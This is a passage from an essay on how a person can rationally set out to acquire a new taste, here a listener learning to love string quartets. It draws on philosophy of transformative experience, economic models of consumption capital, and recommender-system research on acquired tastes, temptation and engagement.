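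The proposal has won little support, and Villiger, who lists Callard among the critics, gives three reasons. First, if an unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh its other benefits, it could presumably outweigh the benefit of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If the value lies in how the discovery feels, the person can't know it beforehand, and if it doesn't, Paul has to explain why it can settle the choice when other values of that kind can't. Third, the value of discovery doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. Bill, for example, might be equally curious about what it is like to love quartets and to love free jazz.

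Revelation also fits Bill badly because it doesn't explain why he would want his love of chamber music to last. Someone curious about what it's like to love chamber music might find out over a single summer and then be content to lose the taste. Bill would be disappointed to lose it, because he suspects that quartets deserve to be loved. Callard's proleptic reasons, whatever their other problems, do account for this.

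### Chang on choices that change the chooser

Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both attribute the change to something that follows the choice, such as a birth or years of listening. Chang argues that a choice can also change the chooser directly. She distinguishes between reasons we find in the world, such as the fact that a meal is nourishing, and reasons we create by committing ourselves to something. We can create the second kind only when the first kind do not settle the choice. Otherwise a person could make any foolish plan rational just by committing to it.

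On Chang's account, reasons run out when two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. She tests for this by improving one option slightly. If the options were exactly equal, any small improvement would settle the choice. But someone torn between having a child and remaining child-free might be just as torn after learning that they would have a part-time nanny for the child.

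Suppose that a life with quartets and a life without them are on a par for Bill, and that he would be just as undecided if the symphony offered free programmes. He could then commit himself to some feature of chamber music, perhaps the way four players have to listen to one another. This would give him a new reason to study it, and he would already be a slightly different person before he heard any more music. If he merely went along with friends who had tickets, he would be "drifting", in Chang's terms, and if he chose arbitrarily he would be "plumping", so he would not have changed himself in either case, though the music might still change him.

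Chang's account captures something the other two miss, which is that people can commit to becoming one kind of person rather than another. But it can help Bill only if the options are on a par, and by his present tastes, pop is much better. Chang could reply that the comparison concerns what would make his life go well, not what he enjoys now. This is plausible, but Bill is badly placed to make that comparison. Even if he committed to quartets, that would only give him a reason to study them, and he would still have to learn to love them.

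### Weighing one self against another

Chang thinks that standard theory can handle the cases that worry Ullmann-Margalit and Paul, because a person can go by her present preferences, provided she has taken into account what she knows about her future ones. An example published by Oxford University Press makes this look harder. Someone who loves Disney World is offered a year's pass that becomes valid when she turns 80. If she considers only her current values, she will pay a lot for it, although she can expect to care little about the place by then. Chang would say that a well-informed buyer takes this future indifference into account, but it is hard to say how much weight she should give it.

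The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes a way to state this precisely. He gives a person a separate "local" utility function for each time in her life, which measures how much she values things at that time. When she makes a decision, she uses a "global" utility, which is a weighted sum of the local ones:

Global utility of an outcome = β₁ × (its utility by her values at time 1) + β₂ × (its utility by her values at time 2) + …

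Each weight β measures how far she takes the values she has at that time into account.

We can simplify this to two selves for Bill. A life with quartets scores 2 by his present values and 9 by the values he would acquire. A life without quartets scores 8, and since he would keep his present values, it scores 8 throughout. If the later self has weight w and the present self has weight 1 − w, then:

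Life with quartets = 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

Life without quartets = 8

Studying quartets scores higher than sticking to pop only if 2 + 7w is greater than 8, so w must be greater than 6/7, or about 0.86. Bill's later self therefore has to count more than six times as much as his present self, even though the later self would be happier with his life than Bill is now. If Bill gave both selves equal weight, quartets would score 5.5 and he should stick to pop.

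Whether that is a lot to ask depends on how we weight the years of Bill's life. Suppose he has forty years of listening ahead of him and gives each year equal weight. If he needs five years to acquire the taste, he will hold his new values for 35 of the forty years, so w is 0.875 and studying is narrowly the better choice. If he needs six years, w falls to 0.85 and studying is narrowly the worse one. It would be strange if being a slightly slow learner made it irrational to take up chamber music, though something like this does seem to be true for someone who starts at 75.

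The present and later Bill's scores may also not share a scale. Pettigrew explains that many decision theorists derive utilities from preferences, and a person's preferences don't fix the scale. Multiplying all her utilities by the same positive number leaves her preferences unchanged. So we can't tell from the later Bill's preferences whether his 9 should be a 12 when we compare it with the present Bill's 2. If it should, study wins whenever w is greater than 0.6.

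Pettigrew doesn't say what the weights should be. One natural proposal is to give more weight to selves whose values resemble one's present values, and he gives reasons for and against it. It would allow a left-wing voter to ignore the right-wing views she may hold in old age. But it would also lead someone who currently prefers time with friends to decide against adopting a child, simply because the parent she would become has different priorities. Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong in the second case. He also doesn't think second-order desires solve the problem, because they can change too. Before adopting, the person wants to be someone who puts friends first, and afterwards she wants to be someone who puts family first.

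Bill's second-order desire is more helpful. He already wants to want quartets, which is a reason to give his later self considerable weight. But we can't determine from this desire whether that weight, w, should be 0.8 or 0.9, and the answer depends on which value we use.

Bill's listening history doesn't supply w either. An engineer might estimate the 2 from the quartets Bill abandons and the 8 from the songs he finishes, and the records of people who came to love quartets might help with the 9. But w is a judgement about how much say a possible later Bill should have over the present Bill's evenings, and two people with identical click logs could reasonably make it differently. A company makes this judgement for its users whether or not it means to. If its recommender ranks songs by predicted immediate response, w is in effect zero. If engineers trained it to maximise Bill's enjoyment over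 forty years, counting every year equally, they would have chosen a much higher w, also without asking him.

### Callard's reply that there is no single choice

Callard thinks all this begins in the wrong place. The Philosophers' Magazine points out that Ullmann-Margalit and Paul still assume that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change takes its own course. In a passage that Thomason quotes, Callard accepts that large transformations can be rational but says their rationality is "not best captured through the framework of decision-making". People become parents gradually. They imagine having children, read about it and watch other people's children to get a sense of what it would be like. This can take years, with fits and starts, and the moment when they finally say "let's go for it" is only one part of the process.

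On this view, Bill never compares two whole lives. He goes to a class on Thursday, and by the next Thursday he hears a little more in the music. In Pettigrew's terms, which Callard wouldn't use, the score that Bill's current values give to a life with quartets rises from 2 as he learns. If the other scores stay the same, he needs a w above 6/7 to justify going on at first, above 3/4 once the score reaches 5, and above 1/2 once it reaches 7. When the score passes 8, his current values alone justify going on.

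Callard is right that a gradual change makes the problem easier, but most of the help comes late. Bill needs his later self's support most in the first months, when he knows least about that self. Those months are easier to justify because they demand little of him. One class takes one evening, and mild curiosity might be enough to justify that. Ullmann-Margalit discussed a strategy of breaking big decisions into small steps. The danger is that a person may take each step for a sensible small reason and end up somewhere she never chose to go.

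The following reply to Callard is a reconstruction based on Paul's work on transformative experience. Paul can accept that some transformations are gradual and still argue that people may be unable to foresee where they lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does the first coffee or dinner, but decades later the couple may find that they could not have imagined the life they now share.

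Paul could add that a gradual change also gradually changes the person judging it. In her best-known thought experiment, a person can become a vampire. All the vampires are delighted with their new lives, but being a vampire is what makes them delighted. If the change took ten years, the person might approve of every step, but her approval might show only that the process was working. Callard would answer that an aspirant is trying to get something right, unlike someone who is merely turning into a vampire. That is a real difference, but only if there is something to get right. It also raises the question of when later approval counts as success.

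Callard and Paul are partly talking about different things. Callard explains how a person can guide herself through a long change, and Paul explains what she can't know when she sets out. Bill needs both accounts because he has to start before he can know where he is going, and then guide himself through the change.

### Learning from people who are like Bill

Other people have tried to learn to love chamber music, and some have succeeded. A recommender could in principle use collaborative filtering on data from their attempts to estimate the probability that Bill's efforts will work. The calculation has so far left out this probability, but knowing it would not give us w.

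Suppose that if Bill tries and fails, he goes back to pop having lost some evenings, and this life scores 7. If his chance of success is p, trying is worth p(2 + 7w) + 7(1 − p). Even if the later self gets all the weight, this exceeds 8 only if p exceeds 1/2. If w is 0.9, p must exceed about 0.77. A good estimate of p would therefore be very useful to him.

Pettigrew defends using evidence about other people's values to predict one's own. He imagines reading a survey in which 70% of a random sample of a population he belongs to assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% assign a low one. If he has no other evidence, he can reasonably be 70% confident that he would value it highly too. He can then treat his own unknown utility like any other uncertain fact, such as whether it will rain.

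The problem is the phrase "a population he belongs to". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss about a woman who learns that half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous. Suppose that only 10% of mothers who decline an epidural describe it that way. If the woman is going to decline one, or isn't sure whether she will, she doesn't know that her own chance of describing childbirth as miraculous is 50%.

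Bill has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 listeners share his record of finished pop songs and abandoned quartets, and 50 of them later come to love quartets. His chance appears to be 5%, suggesting he should give up. But suppose 60 of the 1,000 had also taken a class and told the app what they wanted, and 36 of the 50 successes came from this group. Among people who were trying as Bill is, the chance is 60%, and trying is worthwhile if w is above about 0.95. An ordinary recommender that matched listeners only by what they played would use the 5% figure. It would also have to infer success from plays, even though some people play quartets every night to fall asleep.

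Better records could fix much of this, but they would not answer Paul's objection. She wants people to choose authentically, which for her includes assessing the options from their own point of view. A man blind from birth who is told, correctly, that green will be his favourite colour still doesn't know what seeing green is like. Similarly, a woman may learn from surveys that she would be happier as a mother, but still not understand the life she would be choosing or why it would be worth what she gave up for it.

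In reply, Pettigrew distinguishes using other people's values from using other people as evidence about one's own. If he learned that everyone in the survey had values drastically different from his in every other part of life, he would stop relying on the survey. Someone who just wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to stop. Chang agrees that testimony leaves a person free to decide for herself. That person might hear from an exact double that an experience was fine and still prefer not to risk it.

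Pettigrew seems right that Bill does not become less himself by finding out that most people who take the class end up enjoying quartets. But the survey example doesn't answer another of Paul's arguments. She observes that people seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, yet nobody thinks this is a good reason to have one. The evidence about the later self may be excellent here, but we doubt whether his contentment should count for much with the person deciding. In Bill's calculation, surveys can help estimate p and the 9, while the lobotomy example is about w.

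Casey Doyle, a philosopher whom Brown discusses, objects to relying on algorithms for knowledge of one's own mind. Doyle's example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that predicted its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. It would be odd for the wearer to say she was angry on the basis of the band's prediction. Such predictions rest on generalisations about groups, and Doyle thinks we are entitled to be treated as exceptions to them, because it is up to each of us what we believe, want and intend. When we defer to the algorithm, we give up "the job of making up our own minds".

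Brown replies that people can use a recommendation without deferring to it. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The suggestions led her to question her sexuality, but she reached the answer herself. Doyle's objection doesn't apply to her because he restricts it to people who take a prediction at face value. Brown also cites Pettigrew's work to support the idea that people can learn about themselves from others like them. But Brown warns that users usually don't know why they get a particular recommendation. A woman who gets recommendations aimed at religious conservatives may conclude that she behaves like one, when the system is responding to her neighbourhood.

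Doyle's point is especially strong for Bill, because he is trying to become an exception to what his record predicts. If the app told him that only 5% of listeners like him came to love quartets, Brown's reply would still work. Bill could ask who those listeners were and whether they had been trying, then decide for himself. But recommenders don't normally tell people such things. House noticed something because her screen was full of it. When a system predicts that Bill won't enjoy quartets, it leaves them off his list, and he would have to notice they were missing before he could ask why.

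## The view that taste is a skill built up by use

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who wrote *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), would deny that Bill needs new values. The title is old Latin advice not to argue about tastes, which people usually take to mean that tastes differ and reasoning can't change them. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that tastes barely differ between people and don't change capriciously, so there is no more reason to argue about them than about the Rocky Mountains. When someone's behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden prices such as the time it takes to get anything out of an activity.

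On this view, Bill already wants what music lovers get from music. He can't get much of it from a quartet yet, because he doesn't know how to listen to one.

### Listening as an investment

Stigler and Becker start from a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They think it explains nothing to say that his taste has changed. Instead, they say that he has built up "consumption capital", a stock of skill that makes his listening more rewarding. Their model has three parts:

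U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

S = h(past M, E)

U is the listener's utility, M is the amount of music appreciation he produces and enjoys in a given period, and Z is everything else he enjoys. Appreciation depends on t, the time he gives to music, and S, his skill at listening. More of either increases appreciation, and a skilled listener gets more from each hour. The function h describes how his skill depends on how much music he has appreciated before and on E, his education and other abilities. The utility function U stays the same throughout, which is what Stigler and Becker mean by stable tastes.

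Nobody sells appreciation, but it has a "shadow price", the cost to the listener of producing one more unit:

Shadow price = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of his time (his wage) and MP is the extra appreciation that another hour of listening would produce. A is the value of the time he will save in future because today's listening improves his skill. As his skill grows, MP rises and the same amount of appreciation takes less time, so he consumes more of it.

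Suppose Bill has 100 hours a year for music. (The numbers about Bill in this section are illustrative.) Pop gives him 5 units of enjoyment an hour. Quartets give him 2 at first, rising by 1 for every 200 units of appreciation he accumulates. A unit is worth the same to him whichever music it comes from.

| Year | Quartets: units per hour | Quartets: units that year | Quartets: running total | Pop: units that year | Pop: running total |
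|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 3 | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 450 | 950 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 675 | 1,625 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 1,013 | 2,638 | 500 | 2,500 |

Bill needs thirty minutes of quartets to get one unit of appreciation in the first year, and about six minutes in the fifth. Quartets give him less appreciation than pop for three years, and their running total passes pop's only in the fifth. If he waited a year before starting, he would gain 300 units in the first year and lose about 813 over the next four. Those 813 units are the return on his first year of listening, and A represents this return in the formula. If he had only four years of listening left, he should stick to pop. Stigler and Becker similarly expect people to invest less in music as they get older.

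This removes the problem of choosing for a self with different values. There is only one way of judging Bill's life, so he doesn't need Pettigrew's weights and can compare 2,638 with 2,500 directly.

### Recommenders with an experience level

Computer scientists later built a similar idea into recommenders. Standard systems ignored the order of a user's ratings, so they couldn't represent someone who was learning. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, argued that it would be a mistake to recommend *Seven Samurai* to someone just because he enjoys other action films, since he may come to enjoy it, but only when he is ready.

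They began with a standard formula for the rating a user will give an item:

Predicted rating = α + β(user) + β(item) + γ(user) · γ(item)

The first term is a baseline for all ratings. The two β terms adjust for how generously the user rates and how highly people in general rate the item, and the last term measures how well the item's qualities match the user's tastes. McAuley and Leskovec fitted five versions of the formula, one for each experience level. Users could start at any level and move up at their own pace or not at all, but they could not move down.

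The fitting procedure inferred users' experience levels from their ratings, without labels showing who was experienced. It estimated the five formulas from a first guess at everyone's levels, then reassigned each user's ratings to the levels that predicted them best, without letting any user move down a level. It repeated these two steps until the levels stopped changing.

The data were about 15 million ratings by 1.1 million users of two beer sites, a wine site and Amazon's film and gourmet food pages. On users' most recent ratings, the new model's mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings) was 14% lower than the standard formula's and 10% lower than that of the closest alternative, in which the whole community's tastes changed together over time. On randomly chosen ratings, the reductions were 17% and 13%. Knowing a reviewer's level of experience therefore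 improved predictions more than knowing when she wrote the review.

Hops were the clearest acquired taste. Users at the top level rated almost all strong ales higher than beginners did and almost all lagers lower, by up to half a star. The two groups still agreed about which beers were good, but the experts' ratings were more extreme. McAuley and Leskovec report no products that beginners disliked and experts liked.

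If quartets are like beer, most people who end up loving them liked them a little at first, as Wolfson would expect, and Bill's boredom is a bad sign. But the data come from people who chose to review beer, and someone who found bitter ale undrinkable probably never signed up. Users who gained experience slowly were also more likely to leave. We can therefore learn little from the data about people who, like Bill, start out bored.

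McAuley and Leskovec also acknowledge that "experience" is only their interpretation of the levels. A level could partly reflect how well someone has learned a site's customs, such as that wine reviewers rarely give scores below 85 out of 100. They write that users' tastes change, whereas Stigler and Becker would say that only skill does. The formulas fit both descriptions, so the lower error isn't evidence for either.

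### A course of listening for Bill

McAuley and Leskovec end their paper by asking whether a system could recommend sequences of products that would help a user become an expert. Such a sequence is the most useful thing the skill view offers Bill. He can't tell whether to begin with Haydn or Bartók, but the app might be able to work it out from the listening histories of people who learned before him. It could start him on a short slow movement by Haydn, move on to whole quartets by Haydn and Mozart, and save Bartók for the second year.

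To do this, it would need an estimate of how hard each piece is. Umemoto, Milo and Kitsuregawa, in *Toward Recommendation for Upskilling*, put users' skill and items' difficulty on the same scale, so that a user with a skill of 3 might get an item with a difficulty of 3.1. They estimate an item's difficulty from the skill of the people who usually choose it, assuming that people mostly choose things they can handle. They tried this on data from language learning, cooking, beer and films, but left for later research the question of which items would improve someone's skill. Their assumption is also wrong about Bill, who chooses quartets he can't yet handle. If enough beginners did the same, the system would rate quartets as easy.

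Other researchers have looked for better evidence of skill. *Item Recommendation with Evolving User Preferences and Experience* (2017) adds the wording of people's reviews as evidence. *Item Recommendation with Continuous Experience Evolution of Users using Brownian Motion* (2017) models experience as growing continuously instead of in steps, and reports about 11% to 36% less error than earlier models on 12.7 million ratings.

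More recent systems ask the user. *TrueReason* (2025) describes a recommender for educational material that begins with a conversation about what the learner knows and wants, then updates its estimates as she uses the material. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) studies how to estimate shoppers' knowledge from what they say. Beginners who want a camera tend to describe what they hope to do with it, while experts specify components. By this standard, Bill's request to love chamber music is useful because it marks him as a beginner, even though he can't say what he hopes to hear.

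### Whether more listening brings more enjoyment

The skill view predicts that Bill will get more from each hour as he goes on. Psychologists have long studied a related pattern, the mere exposure effect, in which people like something more simply because they keep encountering it.

In *Discovery Dynamics*, Deezer researchers Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) looked for the effect in the streaming service's listening logs. They studied 125,000 users who had each encountered at least one of 124 newly released tracks 40 times within two months. The chance that they would play a track for at least 30 seconds rose at first, peaked at about the twelfth exposure and then fell. For classic rock albums, which most of the listeners probably knew already, it only fell. The usual explanation is that growing familiarity makes a piece more enjoyable until boredom outweighs it. However, the rise for new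 tracks was only about one percentage point on the fitted curve, from about 79%, since people who play a new track that often are mostly fans already.

Stigler and Becker's equations leave out boredom with a particular piece. This isn't a serious problem for them, because they are writing about music in general, and someone tired of one quartet can play another.

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, built the pattern into a recommender. Their model uses distance to represent how unfamiliar a song is to a user. Each play reduces the distance by an amount that fades over time, as memories do, and they describe this as a form of learning. Interest is highest when the song is neither too strange nor too familiar. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, note that a low play count may mean that a listener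 isn't interested or that his interest hasn't peaked yet, so Bill's few plays of each quartet could mean either.

It isn't even clear what should count as a play. Bill listens to about three minutes of a twelve-minute movement. That would count as a play under the 30-second rule in *Discovery Dynamics*, but as a skip in *Ex2Vec*, which requires more than 80% of the track.

Experiments that ask people what they like avoid this difficulty. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, had 15 adults listen to 40 excerpts about once a day for four weeks. Average liking rose over 28 hearings for both simple and complex music, with no sign of a peak. The best predictor of how much someone liked an excerpt was whether they already listened to similar music. This fits Stigler and Becker's theory, which treats past listening as capital.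 But the excerpts were in broadly popular styles, and the participants were interested enough in music to listen for 40 minutes a day.

Bill may be less lucky. *The Behavioural Economics of Music*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which repetition increased people's liking for familiar pop but not for a relatively unknown classical piece. The skill view can explain this result if early listening brings little enjoyment. But the view doesn't specify how long that period should last, so a second or third year of boredom wouldn't refute it either.

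### Why Bill should invest

In the example, Bill knew how fast his skill would grow and what it would bring him. In reality he would know neither, so he would still need a reason to expect that building the skill will be worthwhile.

Stigler and Becker don't discuss this problem, but an answer can be reconstructed from their view. If tastes barely differ between people, what experienced listeners enjoy is good evidence of what Bill would enjoy if he had their skill. He needn't worry that their values differ from his, so he can treat their reports much as someone learning to type treats reports of how fast trained typists work.

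This answer has merit because it explains why beginners reasonably trust people who know more than they do. But Stigler and Becker weaken it when they repeat Marshall's point that hearing good music increases the demand for it and add "for some persons!" They conclude that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their theory therefore doesn't tell Bill whether hearing good music would make him want more of it.

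Callard's example of Anne and Sue raises a further difficulty, since they enjoy music equally but only Anne wants to take a class. Stigler and Becker would look for a difference in their circumstances, such as Anne's having more free evenings or a better musical education. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, also counts social influences as a kind of capital, so Anne might have more musical friends. Any of these could explain a real case, but if the two women's circumstances were the same, the theory would give no reason to expect only one of them to enrol.

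The theory also makes Bill's project self-cultivation, since he is learning to get more of something he already wants. This seems right for many people who take up a difficult pastime, and it fits Katsafanas's account of how running became easier. It fits Bill less well, because he wants to love quartets in particular and wouldn't switch to free jazz even if it offered slightly more enjoyment per hour of practice.

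### A better ear or a familiar sound

Suppose Bill plays the same Haydn quartet every night for three months and comes to like it. He may have learned to hear how the four parts answer one another, or he may just have got used to the sound. Either way, he gets more enjoyment per hour, which would count as an increase in S.

Playing Bill a quartet he has never heard is one way to tell the difference. *Atonal Music*, a review of research on how people come to enjoy music without a key, distinguishes between expectations about a particular piece and expectations about a style. If Bill has learned only his Haydn quartet, he won't be able to follow the next one, but knowing the style should help him with both. An app could check which he has learned by comparing his responses to unfamiliar quartets now and a year ago.

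Learning a musical style can lead people to like it, but it doesn't always. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* reports nine studies in which 1,185 adults heard melodies in an invented scale. They quickly learned its structure and came to like melodies that followed it and melodies they had heard more often. In *Melodic contour supersedes short-term statistical learning in expressive accentuation*, listeners also learned a new musical grammar quickly, but their familiarity with it didn't change which notes they preferred to hear accented.

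The test with a new quartet also can't show that he has learned to hear something good. A man who has spent years in shops with piped music may enjoy piped music he has never heard before. The psychologist James Cutting showed students lesser-known Impressionist paintings four times as often as famous ones. Afterwards they preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than other students did, which suggests that exposure can create a preference whatever the quality of the work.

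Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, whom critics despise. People came to like the Kinkades less, but their liking for the Millais paintings didn't fall. Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing could therefore serve as a rough test of quality. They had also considered using Armen Eloyan as another example of a bad painter, but dropped him because his paintings grew on them. By their own test, Eloyan's paintings weren't bad, but we would expect the same result if the researchers had simply got used to them.

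Stigler and Becker would probably answer (again a reconstruction) that they can already draw the distinction that matters. They call an addiction beneficial if past consumption increases the enjoyment a person gets from the same amount later, as with music. They call it harmful if past consumption reduces that enjoyment, as when a heroin user needs a larger dose for the same euphoria. Consumption may increase over time in both cases, so they propose to tell them apart by how strongly people respond to prices. If Bill plays more Haydn because each hour now gives him more enjoyment, he should cut back sharply when listening becomes more expensive. If he needs more and more Haydn just to feel calm, he will hardly cut back at all. They could add that if habituation passes this test, Bill has nothing to complain about, because it gives him more enjoyment for his time.

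This test might identify someone who has come to depend on Haydn to fall asleep, but it wouldn't distinguish Bill from a man who has grown equally fond of the music in his dentist's waiting room. Stigler and Becker can accept that, because they want to explain how much music people listen to. Bill took up quartets because he suspected there was something in them to hear, and he would want to know whether he was hearing it.

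## The case for serving the desires users endorse

Stigler and Becker give each person one stable set of tastes, which leaves out people who want something and wish they didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt accounted for such people by distinguishing first-order desires, for things like a cigarette or another episode, from second-order desires, which are about what to desire. One of his examples is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wants to be free of the craving. When he takes the drug, he gets what he wanted in one sense, but Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander to the forces that move him".

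Frankfurt thinks that a person who reflects and sides with one of two conflicting desires makes it more truly his own, and that people partly shape who they are by taking sides in this way. So an addict who sides against his craving but keeps taking the drug is estranged from himself, however strong the craving is.

If this is right, a recommender should serve the desires a user endorses, and it can fail her even when it gives her exactly what she will click on. This sounds promising for Bill, who has already told the app that he wants to want quartets.

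### Brown's argument

Brown bases his criticism of recommenders on Frankfurt's distinction. He thinks living authentically depends partly on "volitional alignment", or acting on desires one endorses. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but on reflection she would rather be a painter. Someone who only counted her hours at the office would badly misjudge which career she prefers on reflection.

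Brown then draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that we can't infer people's preferences from their actions alone. When a smoker lights a cigarette, we can't tell without asking him whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed that he bought another pack. Recommenders have the same problem because they rely mainly on clicks, likes and viewing time. Brown concludes that they work against users' second-order desires "by design".

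This conclusion goes further than Sen's point. If clicks carried no information about what users endorse, a recommender would serve endorsed and unendorsed desires alike. To show that it favours the unendorsed ones, Brown needs evidence that they attract more than their share of clicks. He cites an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. Without being paid to do so, 78% of participants set limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Overall, the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, but it doesn't show how much of the excess is due to recommendations.

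Engineers may also get better at interpreting behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that tries to infer the motivations behind a user's behaviour. If such systems work, Sen's point will apply less to future recommenders than to current ones, though someone would still have to ask users whether they endorsed the inferred motivations.

### Why longer sessions can mean less satisfied users

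*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a mathematical counterpart to Brown's argument. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

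In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as her real ones. She views items one after another, and her session has two phases. In the first, each item is worth v to her on average, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. In the second phase, she has had enough and gets nothing from further items. But each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one automatically. (These letters have nothing to do with the p and w of Bill's earlier calculations.) On average, this gives:

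Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is zero. The user views five items on average, for a benefit of 2.5. The platform then changes its selection and sees the average session grow to six items, which could happen for either of two reasons. If the new items are more satisfying, q has risen to about 0.83 and her benefit has risen to 3. If they are just harder to stop viewing, p has risen to 0.5 and her benefit has fallen to 1.5.

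If the platform keeps raising p, her sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.71, where she views 7.5 items per session and gains nothing. If p rises any further, using the platform makes her worse off than staying away, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles the heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

The platform in this model has no commercial motive and aims only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it measures happiness by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds would make the same mistake if it could observe only their activity. They don't conclude that platforms should avoid all content that appeals to impulse, because such content is often more valuable to users' reflective side as well. In one of their examples, making content harder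 to put down increases both session length and benefit to users up to a point, after which the benefit falls.

### Temptation and enrichment

Kleinberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which items people pick, and work out what a recommender should do about it. They give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value she really gets from the item, and temptation is its immediate pull on her. When she chooses, she takes the option with the highest choice score:

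Choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much enrichment influences her choices. She can always choose something off the platform, which Anwar and colleagues call the outside option.

Suppose that c is 0.25 for Bill and that his outside option this evening is scrolling through social media. (All the numbers about Bill in this section are illustrative.)

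| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete string quartet | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Short slow movement | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Pop song | 3 | 9 | 7.50 |
| Social media (outside option) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |

If the app recommends only the complete quartet, Bill scrolls through social media instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the slow movement, he plays it and gets 6. If it recommends both the slow movement and the pop song, he plays the pop song and gets 3. Adding the pop song therefore halves Bill's enrichment, although on the usual view of choice an extra recommendation can't do much harm, because the user is free to ignore it.

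One of the three researchers had learned this from experience. Their first DVD from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, and they returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, when they had few other options.

A recommender usually doesn't know what else the user could be doing, so it has to work with probabilities:

Expected enrichment = Pr(she picks the item) × its enrichment + Pr(she doesn't) × enrichment of the outside option

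Suppose there is a 70% chance that Bill is on a train with no phone signal and only downloaded music, where he would play the complete quartet rather than look out of the window. Recommending the quartet has an expected enrichment of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, more than the 6 he would get from the slow movement. Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender does best over a series of choices by picking the item with the highest expected enrichment each time. The proof assumes the platform has all the scores and the probability of each outside option. Sometimes the best policy is to recommend something dull or nothing at all, for instance when a student should be revising for an exam.

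In reality, a platform sees neither score. Anwar and colleagues propose to estimate them by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They assume that ratings involve more reflection, and so depend more on enrichment than choices do. If enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in Bill's ratings and 0.25 in his choices, then:

Enrichment = (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2

The pop song has a rating score of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 and a choice score of 7.5, so the formula correctly gives an enrichment of 3. This would be harder in a real system, which would also have to estimate the weights, and a choice shows only that one option scored higher than the others. Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate all the unknowns together from the choices and ratings of many users, and suggest brief surveys to measure how enriching people's outside options are.

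They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, and it produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation alone or enrichment alone. When the alternatives off the platform were tempting and worthless, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept users away from something worse. A second test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and treated their own estimates of how people choose as the truth. In both tests the users behaved according to the model, so the results show that the method works if the model is right, but not that it would leave real people better off.

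### What people did when their desires conflicted

Evidence of the conflict predates streaming. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 101,545 rentals made over four months in 2006 by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. The researchers scored each film by how much people felt they should watch it rather than wanted to.

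Customers kept the "should" films longer, though not by much. The model predicted that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When a customer had two films at home at the same time, she returned the one she had ranked lower first 13.3% of the time if the higher-ranked film was the more worthy of the two, and 11.3% of the time if it wasn't. The tendency to keep worthy films longer weakened as customers gained experience, which suggests that some noticed the problem and did something about it.

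Milkman and colleagues knew when customers returned films but not whether they had watched them. The "should" scores were based on ratings by 145 American volunteers, so they reflect what people in general think is worthy rather than what each customer wanted for herself. A customer who kept *Kokoda Frontline* for three weeks may never have felt she ought to watch it.

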